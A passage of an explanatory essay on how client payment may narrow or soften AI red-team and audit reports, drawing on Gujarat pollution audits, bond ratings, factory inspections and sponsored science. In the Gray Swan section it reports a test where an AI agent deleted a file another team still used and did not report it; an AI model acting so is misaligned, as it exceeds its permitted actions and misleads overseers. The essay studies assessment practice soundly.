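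Majumdar also works for Vijil, a vendor that could benefit if clients bought broader assessments, so the remedy warrants some caution, though the description of current practice fits what others report. The narrowing is also compatible with the view that client payment shapes what red teams report, because a company that has already decided to launch a product has little reason to pay someone to ask whether the product should exist.

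### How funding affects what can be measured

People who blame client payment can accept nearly all of this view and still argue that diffuse harms are hard to measure partly because nobody has paid to make measuring them easier. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that AI's effects on society are neglected because they are hard to predict in a laboratory. For instance, it is fairly easy to stop a model from making openly hostile statements about a group, but subtler associations persist. The paper also argues that the companies facing regulation fund or carry out much of the research and choose which of their own failures to disclose.

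The publication record only modestly supports this reply. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers dealt with a set of high-stakes problems in deployed systems, including persuasion, misinformation and medical use. The difference would probably be larger if company money were the main obstacle. But the category also includes copyright violations and coding errors, which can cost companies a lot, so it is a poor measure of attention to diffuse harms.

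Academics depend on companies for data. Strauss and colleagues note that developers can see how people use their systems, while outside researchers mostly can't. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) attributes the small number of studies of companion-app users to limited access to data. The study had to recreate people's conversations with their AI companions in weekly sessions. A harm can therefore be hard for a university to measure but much easier for the company that holds the logs.

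Social media research has a longer record. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) found that about half of 295 papers in leading journals had an author with recent ties to a company that owns a social media platform. These ties were especially common in research on why users share misinformation and uncommon in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. We would expect this pattern if companies preferred research on their users' behaviour to research on their products. But research on mental health, surely an awkward subject for these companies, had about the average share of ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether the ties changed what researchers studied or whether companies chose researchers who already had suitable interests.

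Companies also decide how long a test can last. Interviewees in *Organization Matters* often described red teaming as a final safety check before release. A check at that stage leaves no time for even a good panel survey.

### Telling the two explanations apart

Most diffuse harms can't settle whether such harms go unreported because they are hard to test or because they cost the client little, since the same features make them both. Bengio and colleagues support the point about cost, writing that companies have less incentive to invest in safety where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

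Help with biological weapons is hard to test for but could be disastrous for the developer. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build such weapons. These companies evidently thought the tests were worth running even though they were difficult and inconclusive. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't keep a harm out of an assessment, although testers can at least question a model about biology, whereas they can't measure loneliness with a prompt.

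Harms that are easy to measure but awkward for the client are a better test of this view. A company can meter its electricity use, so the decline in environmental reporting by AI developers is hard to attribute to difficulty of measurement. If developers also leave other easily measured but embarrassing harms out of their assessments, the measurement explanation is much weaker.

Zhao and colleagues have now shown that a five-week experiment can detect a small social effect of AI assistants, which provides another way to test this view. If diffuse harms went unreported mainly because they were hard to test, paid assessments of widely used chatbots should start to include similar experiments over the next few years, even without a new law or lawsuit to prompt them.

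## The view that paid assessment can be trusted under the right conditions

Serious tests of AI systems cost money, and defenders of client-paid assessment think the developer is usually best placed to pay because it has the funds and controls access to the system. They accept that a client's interests can distort a report, but they think the distortion stays small if the assessor has a reputation to lose, outsiders rely on the report, and the assessor clearly states what the report leaves out.

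Most of the support for this view comes from economic theory about accountants and from proposals by people who work in or near AI assessment. There is also one recent public case, in which a commercial red-teaming firm ranked the models of companies it works with.

### What the money buys

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, make the fullest case for private auditing of AI developers. They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that even a light audit of a frontier developer would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a deeper one lasting several months might cost $1 million or more. Few volunteers could take on work of that size. The non-profits and government institutes that specialise in it probably employ only a few hundred people full-time.

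Red teaming is also getting harder. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) interviewed Matt Fredrikson, chief executive of Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh firm that runs public contests in breaking AI models. The best performer in its early contests was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at tricking chatbots. Attacking an AI agent, which browses the web and acts for its user, takes more technical skill, and Fredrikson said fewer people are now able and willing to do it.

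Outside evaluators need access as well as skill. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that they have mostly tested models through external interfaces, although the risks also depend on how developers use and govern the models internally. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company has started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR will publish its risk assessments.

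A developer can grant access without paying for the assessment, so the need for access is a weaker argument for payment than the need for skilled time. An assessor that charges nothing may still have financial ties to developers. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, states in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that it had carried out no paid evaluations as of the policy's last update. Yet 38% of its 2025 revenue came from donations by employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, adds that the hope of a job or of future access could influence an evaluator. Defenders of paid work can fairly reply that a fee is at least easy to disclose.

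### Reputation as a deposit

The economic argument comes from DeAngelo's *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981). An accounting firm that already audits a company has an advantage over any newcomer, so it expects to profit from keeping that client. This gives it a reason to overlook a problem when the client threatens to leave. But if this is discovered, the firm may lose its other clients too. A large firm has more profit to lose this way than a small one, so DeAngelo expected larger firms to be more independent.

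In symbols, honesty pays when

g < p × L

where g is the profit the firm keeps by pleasing the client, p is the chance that others discover what it did, and L is the profit it would then lose elsewhere. Suppose that a client worth $200,000 in future profit wants a finding removed, and that exposure would cost the firm $2.5 million. Honesty pays if the chance of exposure is above 8%. A small firm with only $150,000 to lose elsewhere would be better off giving in even if exposure were certain, unless its conscience or the law stopped it.

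Some evidence suggests that auditors don't simply give large clients the reports they want. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) found that, among potentially distressed companies, auditors were more likely to warn that a client might not survive when the client was one of their larger ones.

The argument depends on several conditions that hold to varying degrees for AI. One is that each client makes up a small share of the auditing firm's business, which is difficult when there are few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues note that accounting rules often treat getting 10% or 15% of a firm's fees from one client as a worrying dependence, and that AI auditors may struggle to stay below those levels.

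Other clients must also have a reason to leave a discredited testing firm. Companies leave a disgraced auditor because investors no longer trust the accounts it signs. A private red team report may have no readers outside the company that bought it. The testing firm's reputation then depends mainly on other buyers, who probably share the client's priorities.

Published audit results would have readers besides the client. Brundage and colleagues expect businesses and governments to choose AI suppliers partly by their audits, and think an audit could help a buyer show in court that it took reasonable care. An auditing firm that kept missing serious failures would then be selling something of little value. But a developer, which usually has much more money than its auditor, might sue over a harsh but fair report that hurt its share price. That risk could frighten honest auditors, so Brundage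 and colleagues recommend limited legal protection for those who follow good practice.

### Safeguards for commercial auditors

Brundage and colleagues think for-profit firms can be independent because an auditor's reputation depends almost entirely on the quality and integrity of its work. They also recommend other safeguards. A lead auditor should own no shares in the developer. An audit firm should keep its audits separate from its consulting, disclose its financial ties and avoid depending heavily on one client. People who move between developers and auditors should wait before working on audits that involve their former employer.

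The paper also recommends standard contract terms, so that a developer can't shop around for the most accommodating auditor. The auditor should choose the methods and be free to widen the scope after finding something unexpected. The developer may correct factual errors in a draft, but the auditor should keep a record of the developer's objections. An oversight body, modelled on the one that inspects the auditors of American public companies, could check the auditors' work and withdraw their credentials.

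Even with these safeguards, Brundage and colleagues support client payment only with reservations. They warn that an auditor on a flat fee may still believe that future work depends on favourable findings. They wanted progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026, and they would rule out payment by the developer for audits meant to give high assurance.

The proposed audits would cover some social harms, including addiction to AI and emotional dependence on it. They would not be designed to cover the gradual loss of skills or the transformation of the economy. The paper doesn't oppose auditing these, but it concentrates on harms that can be linked directly to what a company did or failed to do. Most of the paper's authors work at universities and non-profits, so a client is unlikely to have dictated this limit. A more likely explanation is that diffuse harms are hard to test and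 trace. Even an entirely independent auditor who followed the proposal could therefore miss the slowest harms.

### The case for a narrow report

Developers describe outside assessment as a set of limited jobs. The Frontier Model Forum describes reviewers who check whether a test of biological knowledge measures the ability to make a weapon or only ordinary microbiology. Other reviewers check whether the developer has drawn conclusions that its evidence doesn't support. The forum thinks this work should complement a developer's internal testing, and that outsiders should receive only the minimum information they need. It values assessors' independent judgement, but the developer still decides when to bring them in and how deeply they investigate. OpenAI has gone further and named four areas for outside assessors to work on (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

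A narrow assessment can be honest. A firm hired to find data leaks does nothing wrong by ignoring job losses, as long as nobody mistakes its report for an assessment of the whole system. Desai (2026) warns in *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal* that customers may make this mistake when major risks fall outside the scope. Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells such assessments, wants assessors to state what they left out, as does OWASP. Brundage and colleagues would also require a reason for each exclusion, such as a lack of resources or the developer's refusal to give access.

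Buck, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood, gives a more principled defence of narrow work in a post on the forum LessWrong. Buck distinguishes "fact generation" from "evidence analysis". Red teaming a model's safeguards and breaking into a company's network with its permission both generate facts. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it analysed mostly existing evidence. Buck thinks the two jobs call for different skills, sees little reason for the same organisation to do both, and criticises *Frontier AI Auditing* for conflating them.

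Similarly, nobody blames a hospital technician who measures a patient's blood sugar for missing a broken leg, because a doctor is responsible for the patient. On this view, a red team's narrow scope is not a fault in itself, but someone has to be responsible for the full range of risks.

Brundage and colleagues would give that responsibility to a lead auditor, who coordinates the specialists and is accountable for the conclusions. A company that buys a two-week test of its chatbot is unlikely to hire one. In the Japanese procedure, the client's own managers do this job and consider the effect on the business, so nobody has to ask how the chatbot affects people who never use it. Under Buck's distinction, the red team is not to blame for this omission, but the question still goes unassigned.

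### Which harms an insurer would pay to find

An insurer could read an assessment more critically than the client would. If it covers a company's AI system and the system causes an expensive accident, the insurer pays, so it has little use for a flattering report. Brundage and colleagues consider insurers natural candidates to hire auditors for this reason. Two of the group work at the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has an obvious interest in the idea.

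AIUC has since partnered with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. Desai describes their offering as a combination of a SOC 2 examination, a common check on how a company protects its customers' data, and certification under AIUC's own standard. The certification involves quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Insurers could offer better terms to companies that pass, which would give companies a reason to buy an assessment even if they would rather not know what it finds. The company being examined ordinarily pays for a SOC 2 examination, so the main change is that insurers would want the results.

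But an insurer cares about the claims it expects to pay. It has good reason to test whether an agent leaks personal data or deletes a customer's files. It would also care about skewed hiring advice where rejected applicants can sue and the policy covers the damages. A user who slowly loses the ability to write without help is unlikely to bring a claim, so the insurer has almost as little reason as the client to look for that harm. Many policies also last only a year, and the harm may take ten years to develop.

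Asbestos is a partial counterexample, since insurers eventually paid for diseases that took decades to appear. By then, doctors had linked the diseases to asbestos and courts had held companies liable. Nobody has yet traced a loss of writing skills to one chatbot well enough to support a similar lawsuit.

Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work best for the operational risks of using AI, and note that some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related harms from their policies. Insurers could make it harder for a client to soften a finding about a costly failure, but they would do much less about harms that cost neither of them money.

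### A firm that ranks its own clients

In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models perform on the firm's safety tests. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks and 78 model releases, and Gray Swan says it publishes every result. The most quoted test measures how often an AI agent cheats on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that Gray Swan asked to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

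OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Several of the ranked developers do business with Gray Swan. Kahn reports that the firm helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models before release. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also helped sponsor $300,000 in prizes for one of its contests in autumn 2026. Gray Swan published a very poor result for a company it works with and that had just put up prize money. This is decent evidence that commercial ties don't always stop a firm from embarrassing a client.

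Two other clients did very well, but that isn't much evidence of favouritism, given how badly Google's model did. Outsiders can't simply rerun the tests, though, because Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train their models on them.

The Tracker is also quite different from a confidential assessment. Gray Swan chose what to test and had already decided to publish, and the publicity may well bring it customers. In its private contests for developers, participants sign non-disclosure agreements, so the public can't compare what the firm tells clients with what it publishes.

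Its choice of tests also shows that when a commercial firm sets its own scope, it can look beyond harms that fall on its clients. The tests include sycophancy, where a model flatters or agrees with users too readily, and dark patterns, which are tricks that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Neither necessarily costs a developer money, and dark patterns may even earn some. But these are tests of what models do, and none of the Tracker's nine risk areas is devoted to job losses or the gradual loss of skills.

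### Omissions that nobody discovers

*Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, reports that DeAngelo defined audit quality as the probability that an auditor both discovers a problem and reports it. Concern for its reputation can encourage an assessor to do both, but only if someone might later find out that it didn't. A leak of customer records after a clean security report embarrasses both the assessor and its client, but it is much harder to show that a red team should have noticed a chatbot making its users lonelier.

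Suppose the invented firm with $2.5 million to lose finds early signs that a product erodes users' skills, and the client wants them left out. If there is a 1% chance that anyone will expose the omission, and exposure would come in ten years, the expected loss is worth about $9,600 today at a 10% discount rate. The firm would keep $200,000 by giving in. With the same delay, the chance of exposure would have to exceed about 21% for honesty to be more profitable. Similarly, large accounting firms seem to do no better than smaller ones on some private-company audits where a failure is unlikely to come to light.

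Reputation is an even weaker safeguard against leaving a risk out of an assessment's scope than against deleting a finding, because a firm that never tested for the risk has nothing to hide and can show that its contract didn't cover it. If a study in 2036 shows that an AI assistant damaged its users' skills, an assessor who had reported "no significant risks to users" would look foolish, but one who had written "long-term effects on skills not tested" would not. The second report is more honest, and readers in 2026 could see the gap and ask someone else to fill it. But the disclaimer also protects the assessor's reputation, so concern for its reputation gives the assessor no reason to run the missing test.

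## What other industries show about assessors paid by the assessed

Researchers cannot easily observe whether reputation restrains paid assessors of AI, but they have checked some of the results in other industries, where companies have paid their own assessors for decades. They have mostly studied whether payment changes the answers an assessor reports, which bears on softening. There are fewer and weaker studies of whether payment changes which questions the assessor examines, which is closer to scoping out.

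### False pollution readings in Gujarat

The best evidence on what assessors report comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme there has required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits the factory three times, measures pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. On paper, the scheme had safeguards: audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

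In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to find out how well audits functioned when factories paid for them. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind of factory in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

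To check the auditors' readings, the researchers sent staff from independent engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places. At factories under the usual system, these back-checks found about 56% of readings within the legal limit, while the auditors reported a figure 29 percentage points higher. The auditors' invented readings also clustered just below the limit, presumably because a narrow pass attracts less attention than a very low reading. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported levels between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of factories, while the back-checks found levels in that range at only 19%.

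The trial covered 473 factories in two industrial regions. For a random half of them, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor and paid it a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Colleges rechecked a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy, from 35,000 rupees an audit for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

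False reporting fell by about 80%. Auditors still overstated the share of readings within the limit, but by about 5 percentage points instead of 29. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms reported more pollution at factories in the new system than at those in the old one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest firms.

Factories also cut their pollution under the new system. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found it 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group enlarge this estimate, and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator acted mainly on extreme violations,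 so an honest report mattered most when it showed one. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

Every factory in the new system got all the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. The researchers had too few factories to test the changes separately, and some would probably fail alone. For example, paying auditors from a central fund wouldn't stop a factory from picking a lenient one if it still made the choice. An auditor chosen by someone else could still take the larger fee and make up the readings if nobody checked them. There is some evidence on the accuracy bonus, because reported pollution in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began. But the bonus began for all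 the auditors in the new system at once, so another change that year might explain the rise.

The trial is therefore strong evidence against letting a company choose and pay its assessor with hardly any checks. It is much weaker evidence that changing who pays would help on its own. Duflo and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. About 30% of the factories filed no report in a typical year, and the two-year trial was too short to show whether auditors and back-checkers would eventually collude.

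Moore and colleagues' theory of unconscious bias doesn't fit Gujarat very well, because an auditor who reports a reading without taking it knows the reading is made up. The false reporting was at least partly dishonesty, and it responded to incentives. Testers with a subtler bias might respond less to the same incentives.

The Gujarat rules also fixed the list of pollutants, so a factory could get its auditor to report a false figure for ammonia but couldn't have ammonia taken off the list. The trial is therefore evidence about how paid assessors handle findings they should report, but not about what clients leave out of the scope.

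### Smaller effects in bond ratings and factory inspections

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors once paid for these grades, but in the early 1970s the two best-known American agencies began charging the issuers, the companies that sell the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in July 1974. Between those dates, both agencies graded the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P.

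*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's grades for corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave higher grades while it alone charged issuers. After S&P also began charging them, its grades rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category, and the difference disappeared. Grades rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade.

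This is what people who blame client payment would predict. However, the switch wasn't randomised and happened only once, at one agency, so other changes at S&P could have played a part. It is also unclear which grades were right. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) studied the same period and found that agencies became relatively better at predicting default after they started charging issuers. Bonsall attributes this to contracts encouraging issuers to share private information, so some of the higher grades may have been deserved.

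More recent comparisons are no clearer. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compares three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. Of the issuer-paid agencies, S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Because the comparison includes only one investor-paid agency, it can't separate the effect of that agency's business model from its other characteristics. Still, S&P and Fitch differed in strictness even though issuers pay both, so payment is clearly not the only thing that makes an agency lenient.

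CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises preliminary evidence that investors' own preferences can also bias the ratings they pay for, unless other investors in the company scrutinise those ratings. If the same is true of AI, a red team paid by a charity or a regulator would have a different bias, though perhaps a useful one.

How close assessors are to the client may matter, as well as who pays them. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one rating agency's grades for complex bundles of debt. It found that the agency's internal surveillance team judged more accurately than the team closer to the business, although the same clients paid for both.

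Bond investors can partly protect themselves by comparing ratings paid for by issuers with ratings paid for by investors. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* (Badoer, Demiroglu and James, 2019) found that investors demanded higher interest when the issuer-paid rating was the more favorable of the two. An AI company's customers rarely have a second assessment to compare.

Factory inspections offer a much larger sample. Clothing and electronics brands hire private auditors to check their suppliers for violations such as child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits. Either the brand or the supplier pays. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 of these audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. Auditors recorded about 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid.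 The average audit recorded 6.5 violations, so the difference is roughly 0.6 per audit.

The researchers compared audits of the same factory at different times, so permanent differences between factories can't explain the gap. The brands nearly always decided who paid, and interviews suggested that they didn't base the decision on a factory's record. But payment wasn't randomly assigned, and the study used it mainly as a control while testing other explanations. The study also counts only the violations that auditors recorded. Without back-checks like those in Gujarat, it can't show how many they missed or ignored.

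Payment seems to matter here about as much as who is on the inspection team, which a client could change without paying any differently. Teams of men and women recorded about 7% more violations than all-male teams. Teams that included someone who had inspected the factory before recorded about 4% fewer than teams that didn't.

Company audits are universal and their fees are often public, but almost every company pays its own auditor, so there are hardly any audits with a different payer for comparison. Researchers instead study whether auditors treat clients who pay more differently from clients who pay less, and the results are mixed. *Does Size Matter?* found auditors more willing to warn about larger clients, which points away from the view that client payment makes auditors lenient, though Moore and colleagues cite indirect evidence for that view. A large fee may make the auditor more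 dependent on the client, but it may also pay for more hours of checking, and a large client's collapse would bring more lawsuits. These influences could cancel out, so a weak link between fees and lenient audits would not show that client payment is harmless.

### Good methods and convenient results in medicine

Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) examined 75 papers that had compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-sponsored studies were roughly 30% more likely to report that a treatment worked. This comparison drew on 25 papers covering almost 3,000 studies, according to *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), a National Academies workshop record that mistakenly gives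 the difference as 30 times.

The written conclusions of company-sponsored studies were also about 17% less likely to agree with the results in the same paper. This estimate comes from only six papers, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 30%. The pattern resembles softening, because the numbers stay in the report while the wording around them becomes more favorable.

One innocent explanation is that companies choose to test the drugs they expect to work. The review compared existing studies, so it can't rule this out. Another weakness, according to Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*, is that the results of 19 papers on the size of the reported benefits varied too much to combine.

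Lundh and colleagues found that standard checks for bias, such as whether a trial concealed who was getting the real drug, could not explain the difference between sponsors. A company can run a trial well and still choose an easy comparison for its drug. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview which found that most industry-funded trials compared a new drug with a placebo, a different dose of the same drug or another product from the same company. Doctors can't learn from such trials whether a rival's drug works better.

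Sponsors sometimes changed the report as well. Researchers compared a drug company's internal documents on gabapentin, a medicine for nerve pain, with what it published. Lisa Bero, who studies research bias, told the National Academies workshop that the company had left some trials unpublished and in others had replaced the planned main outcome with one that reached statistical significance. Comparing drafts with final reports in the same way would expose softening in AI assessments. This is rarely possible because such documents tend to come out only through lawsuits, and companies can sometimes use legal privilege to keep even their investigations of security breaches out of court.

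The effect of sponsorship varies widely between industries. Bero told the same workshop that reviews sponsored by the tobacco industry were almost 90 times more likely than others to conclude that second-hand smoke was harmless. In food research, the University of Sydney's *Full extent of bias into food industry research remains unknown* (2016) reports that sponsored studies tended to favour the sponsor, but the difference was not statistically significant. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* cites an analysis in which industry-funded nutrition studies had 3.2% more positive findings. Applying a figure from any one of these fields to AI would be a mistake.

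### Which questions sponsors pay for

Choosing the question for a scientific study is like setting the scope of a red team exercise, and a sponsor can influence that choice without anyone falsifying a result. For example, a soft drinks company might fund excellent research on exercise and none on sugar. Each study could be accurate, yet someone who read them all would think obesity is mostly caused by a lack of exercise.

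The main survey of the evidence on how industry sponsorship affects research agendas is a scoping review, which maps the research on a topic without reducing it to one number. The University of Sydney (2018), where lead author Alice Fabbri worked, announced the results. Fabbri's team searched three databases for studies from any field. They excluded studies that dealt only with later stages of research, such as methods or conclusions, which left 36 articles.

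Nineteen of these studies counted research topics and compared them by sponsor. They found that companies tend to favour research on products, processes and activities that can be sold. According to Bero, food companies were more likely to fund work on single nutrients than on whole diets. A company can add a vitamin to a breakfast cereal and advertise it, but it can't easily make money from the finding that people should eat more vegetables and fewer packaged foods. The pattern seems similar in cannabis research. *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* describes company-sponsored professorships that two Canadian universities announced just after legalisation. The professorships' topics included the plant's medical potential, its genetics in cold climates and laboratory methods for making its compounds.

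Seven more articles drew on companies' internal documents and are better evidence of motive. They describe companies trying to reshape whole fields by funding topics that supported their legal and political positions. Tobacco companies, for instance, funded research through the Center for Indoor Air Research. Bero reports that the centre's peer-reviewed projects avoided second-hand smoke and covered topics such as whether office plants improve the air and what fumes carpets give off. Bero calls the carpet studies "distracting research". The centre funded work on second-hand smoke through separate projects that were not peer reviewed, and the industry used these in court. Bero also says that gambling companies tend to fund research on the psychology or genetics of people who become addicted, rather than on the design of the games.

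The other ten articles used surveys and interviews, in which researchers were generally aware that a sponsor could influence their priorities. This is the least persuasive part of the evidence. *Alcohol industry involvement in science*, a review of alcohol researchers' views on industry money, notes that it collected opinions, not measurements. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* argues that people may also fail to notice influences on their own choices. The advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiment did fail to notice them. Interviews could therefore understate the problem, or overstate it if researchers repeat suspicions about their colleagues.

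Some studies have found no effect. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* reports that earlier work is divided. Some researchers found that ties to industry pull academic research towards private needs, while others found no significant shift. Fabbri, Chartres and Bero, in *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda*, sorted 121 long-term studies of diet and obesity by topic and funder. Fabbri, Chartres and colleagues did the same for randomised trials in a companion paper. Neither paper found a statistically significant difference in topics between funders.

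The researchers blamed this partly on published articles that failed to disclose food industry money. They then started with the companies instead and traced projects that Coca-Cola and Mars had paid for. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that 40% of the projects dealt with lack of exercise as a cause of ill health and 10% with highly processed food. According to the National Academies, Coca-Cola in particular was much more likely to fund research on exercise than on sugar.

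The same change of method would help in studying AI red teams. Researchers who read only published reports could easily miss a bias in scope, because many reports stay private and the published ones may not mention who chose the topics. Starting from a list of everything a client had commissioned would work better, but only the client or its testing firms could supply that list.

The figures for food companies are also limited because they don't show what other funders were paying for at the time. If 40% of public money for research on the same illnesses had also gone to exercise, the companies would only have been following a trend. Almost all research on agendas has a version of this problem, because nobody knows which questions scientists would have asked without the sponsor. The 19 studies that counted topics each covered a single point in time, so they can't show whether sponsors changed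 scientists' interests or chose scientists whose interests already suited them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues couldn't resolve this question for social media research either.

Much of this evidence also comes from the same few people. Bero co-wrote the scoping review, both obesity papers and the Cochrane review, and gave the workshop talk. This doesn't discredit the work, but independent teams have confirmed it less often than the number of papers might suggest.

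The case that companies fund questions that suit them is fairly strong. This is unsurprising, since sponsors can fund whatever they like, as Bero acknowledges. It is less certain how much this distorts overall knowledge, because that depends on whether other funders fill the gaps. Medicine has large public funders that can pay for studies of sugar if Coca-Cola won't.

### How far the evidence carries over to AI

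The fields differ in who chooses the questions and in how an outsider could check the answers.

| Field | Who sets the questions | How an outsider can check later |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution audits in Gujarat | The regulator | Measure the same pollutant again |
| Bond ratings | Nobody needs to, since the question is always whether the borrower will repay | See whether the borrower defaults |
| Factory inspections | Mostly the brand, in its code of conduct | Send a second team |
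| Drug trials | Mostly the sponsor | Compare the article with the trial plan, or run another trial |
| Commercial AI red teaming | Mostly the client | Repeat the attacks, if the tester shares them and the model hasn't changed |

The cleanest estimates of payment's effect come from the first three rows, where the assessed company had little say over the questions. They show that payment can change the answers even when everyone agrees on what to measure. An AI client has an easier option than the factory owners in Gujarat, because it can keep an awkward subject out of the contract and still receive an honest report.

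Back-checks would be possible for some AI risks. Suppose a firm reports that 2% of 1,000 attempts to extract customer records succeeded, and a second team reruns a random 200 of them on a saved copy of the same model. If the firm's figure is right, about four should succeed. Chatbots vary their replies, so six or seven successes would not be suspicious, but 24 would mean something was wrong with the first report. Testing firms that expected such checks would have a reason to be careful, as the auditors in Gujarat did.

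The second team in this example would only rerun the attempts to extract customer records. If the contract didn't cover worse service for people who write in dialect, the back-check wouldn't test for it either. To catch such omissions, the back-check would have to start from a list of harms written by someone other than the client, as the Gujarat back-checks started from the regulator's list of pollutants.

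For the slow, diffuse harms at the centre of this dispute, there is usually no test that a second assessor could repeat. A back-checker in Gujarat could put a probe in the chimney and get a number that the auditor, the factory and the regulator would all accept. Nobody has an equivalent measurement for how much a chatbot weakens its users' writing. Even harms that a red team can provoke in a transcript may have no agreed standard of severity, as with Changi Airport's chatbot, so two honest teams could disagree. This makes the effect of payment harder to detect in AI and probably makes a slanted judgement easier to defend.

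Who reads the report also matters. Factories in Gujarat wanted a clean result to show the regulator, and bond issuers wanted a good grade to show investors. A company that hires a red team for its own information has no such audience, so the Gujarat finding is a poor guide to private tests for harms that would fall on the client. It is more relevant when outsiders rely on the assessment, as with legally required audits or the outside assessments that developers summarise in system cards. Random assignment of testers, which some people propose for AI, would help most in those cases.

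The research on sponsored science is a better match for the private contract. Like the buyer of a red team exercise, a drug or food company usually wants true answers to the questions it pays for. Either can get a skewed picture by spending its money only on what it wants to know, without plotting as the tobacco industry did. But the research on agendas has the weakest methods of all this evidence. The Gujarat trial changed who chose and paid the auditors, then measured how the same firms' reports changed. None of the 19 studies that counted research topics ran a comparable test of how funding affects the questions scientists ask.

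## Where a risk can drop out between contract and published report

Nobody has run a trial like Gujarat's on AI red teams, so nobody has measured how an AI report changes when someone other than the client pays for it. The evidence on AI covers separate steps of an engagement. Researchers have measured what happens at a few steps, and testers have described some others in interviews. For the rest, there are only arguments and companies' accounts of their own practice.

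### Who tests, and who funds them

The best figures on payment come from *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, which traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. A small group of outside organisations, many of which worked with several developers, ran the rest, roughly two per system card. Some of these organisations received money from developers they help to evaluate. The group's funding came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was more concentrated than chance would explain.

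These figures don't show that the money changed anything, because the mapping records who ran each evaluation and who funds that organisation but doesn't compare what evaluators found under different payers. It also relies on what evaluators and funders disclose, so it would miss a fee that neither disclosed. The 68% may be the most telling figure. If a client's priorities can narrow an outsider's report, they presumably influence the client's own tests at least as much, and those tests make up most of the public record.

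The choice of assessor also determines much of the scope. Brundage and colleagues describe a market with a few specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies. These four evaluators are known mainly for work on autonomous AI, deception, biological risks and cybersecurity. A developer could hire all four, pay them well and promise them complete freedom, and still have no specialist in dependence or job losses.

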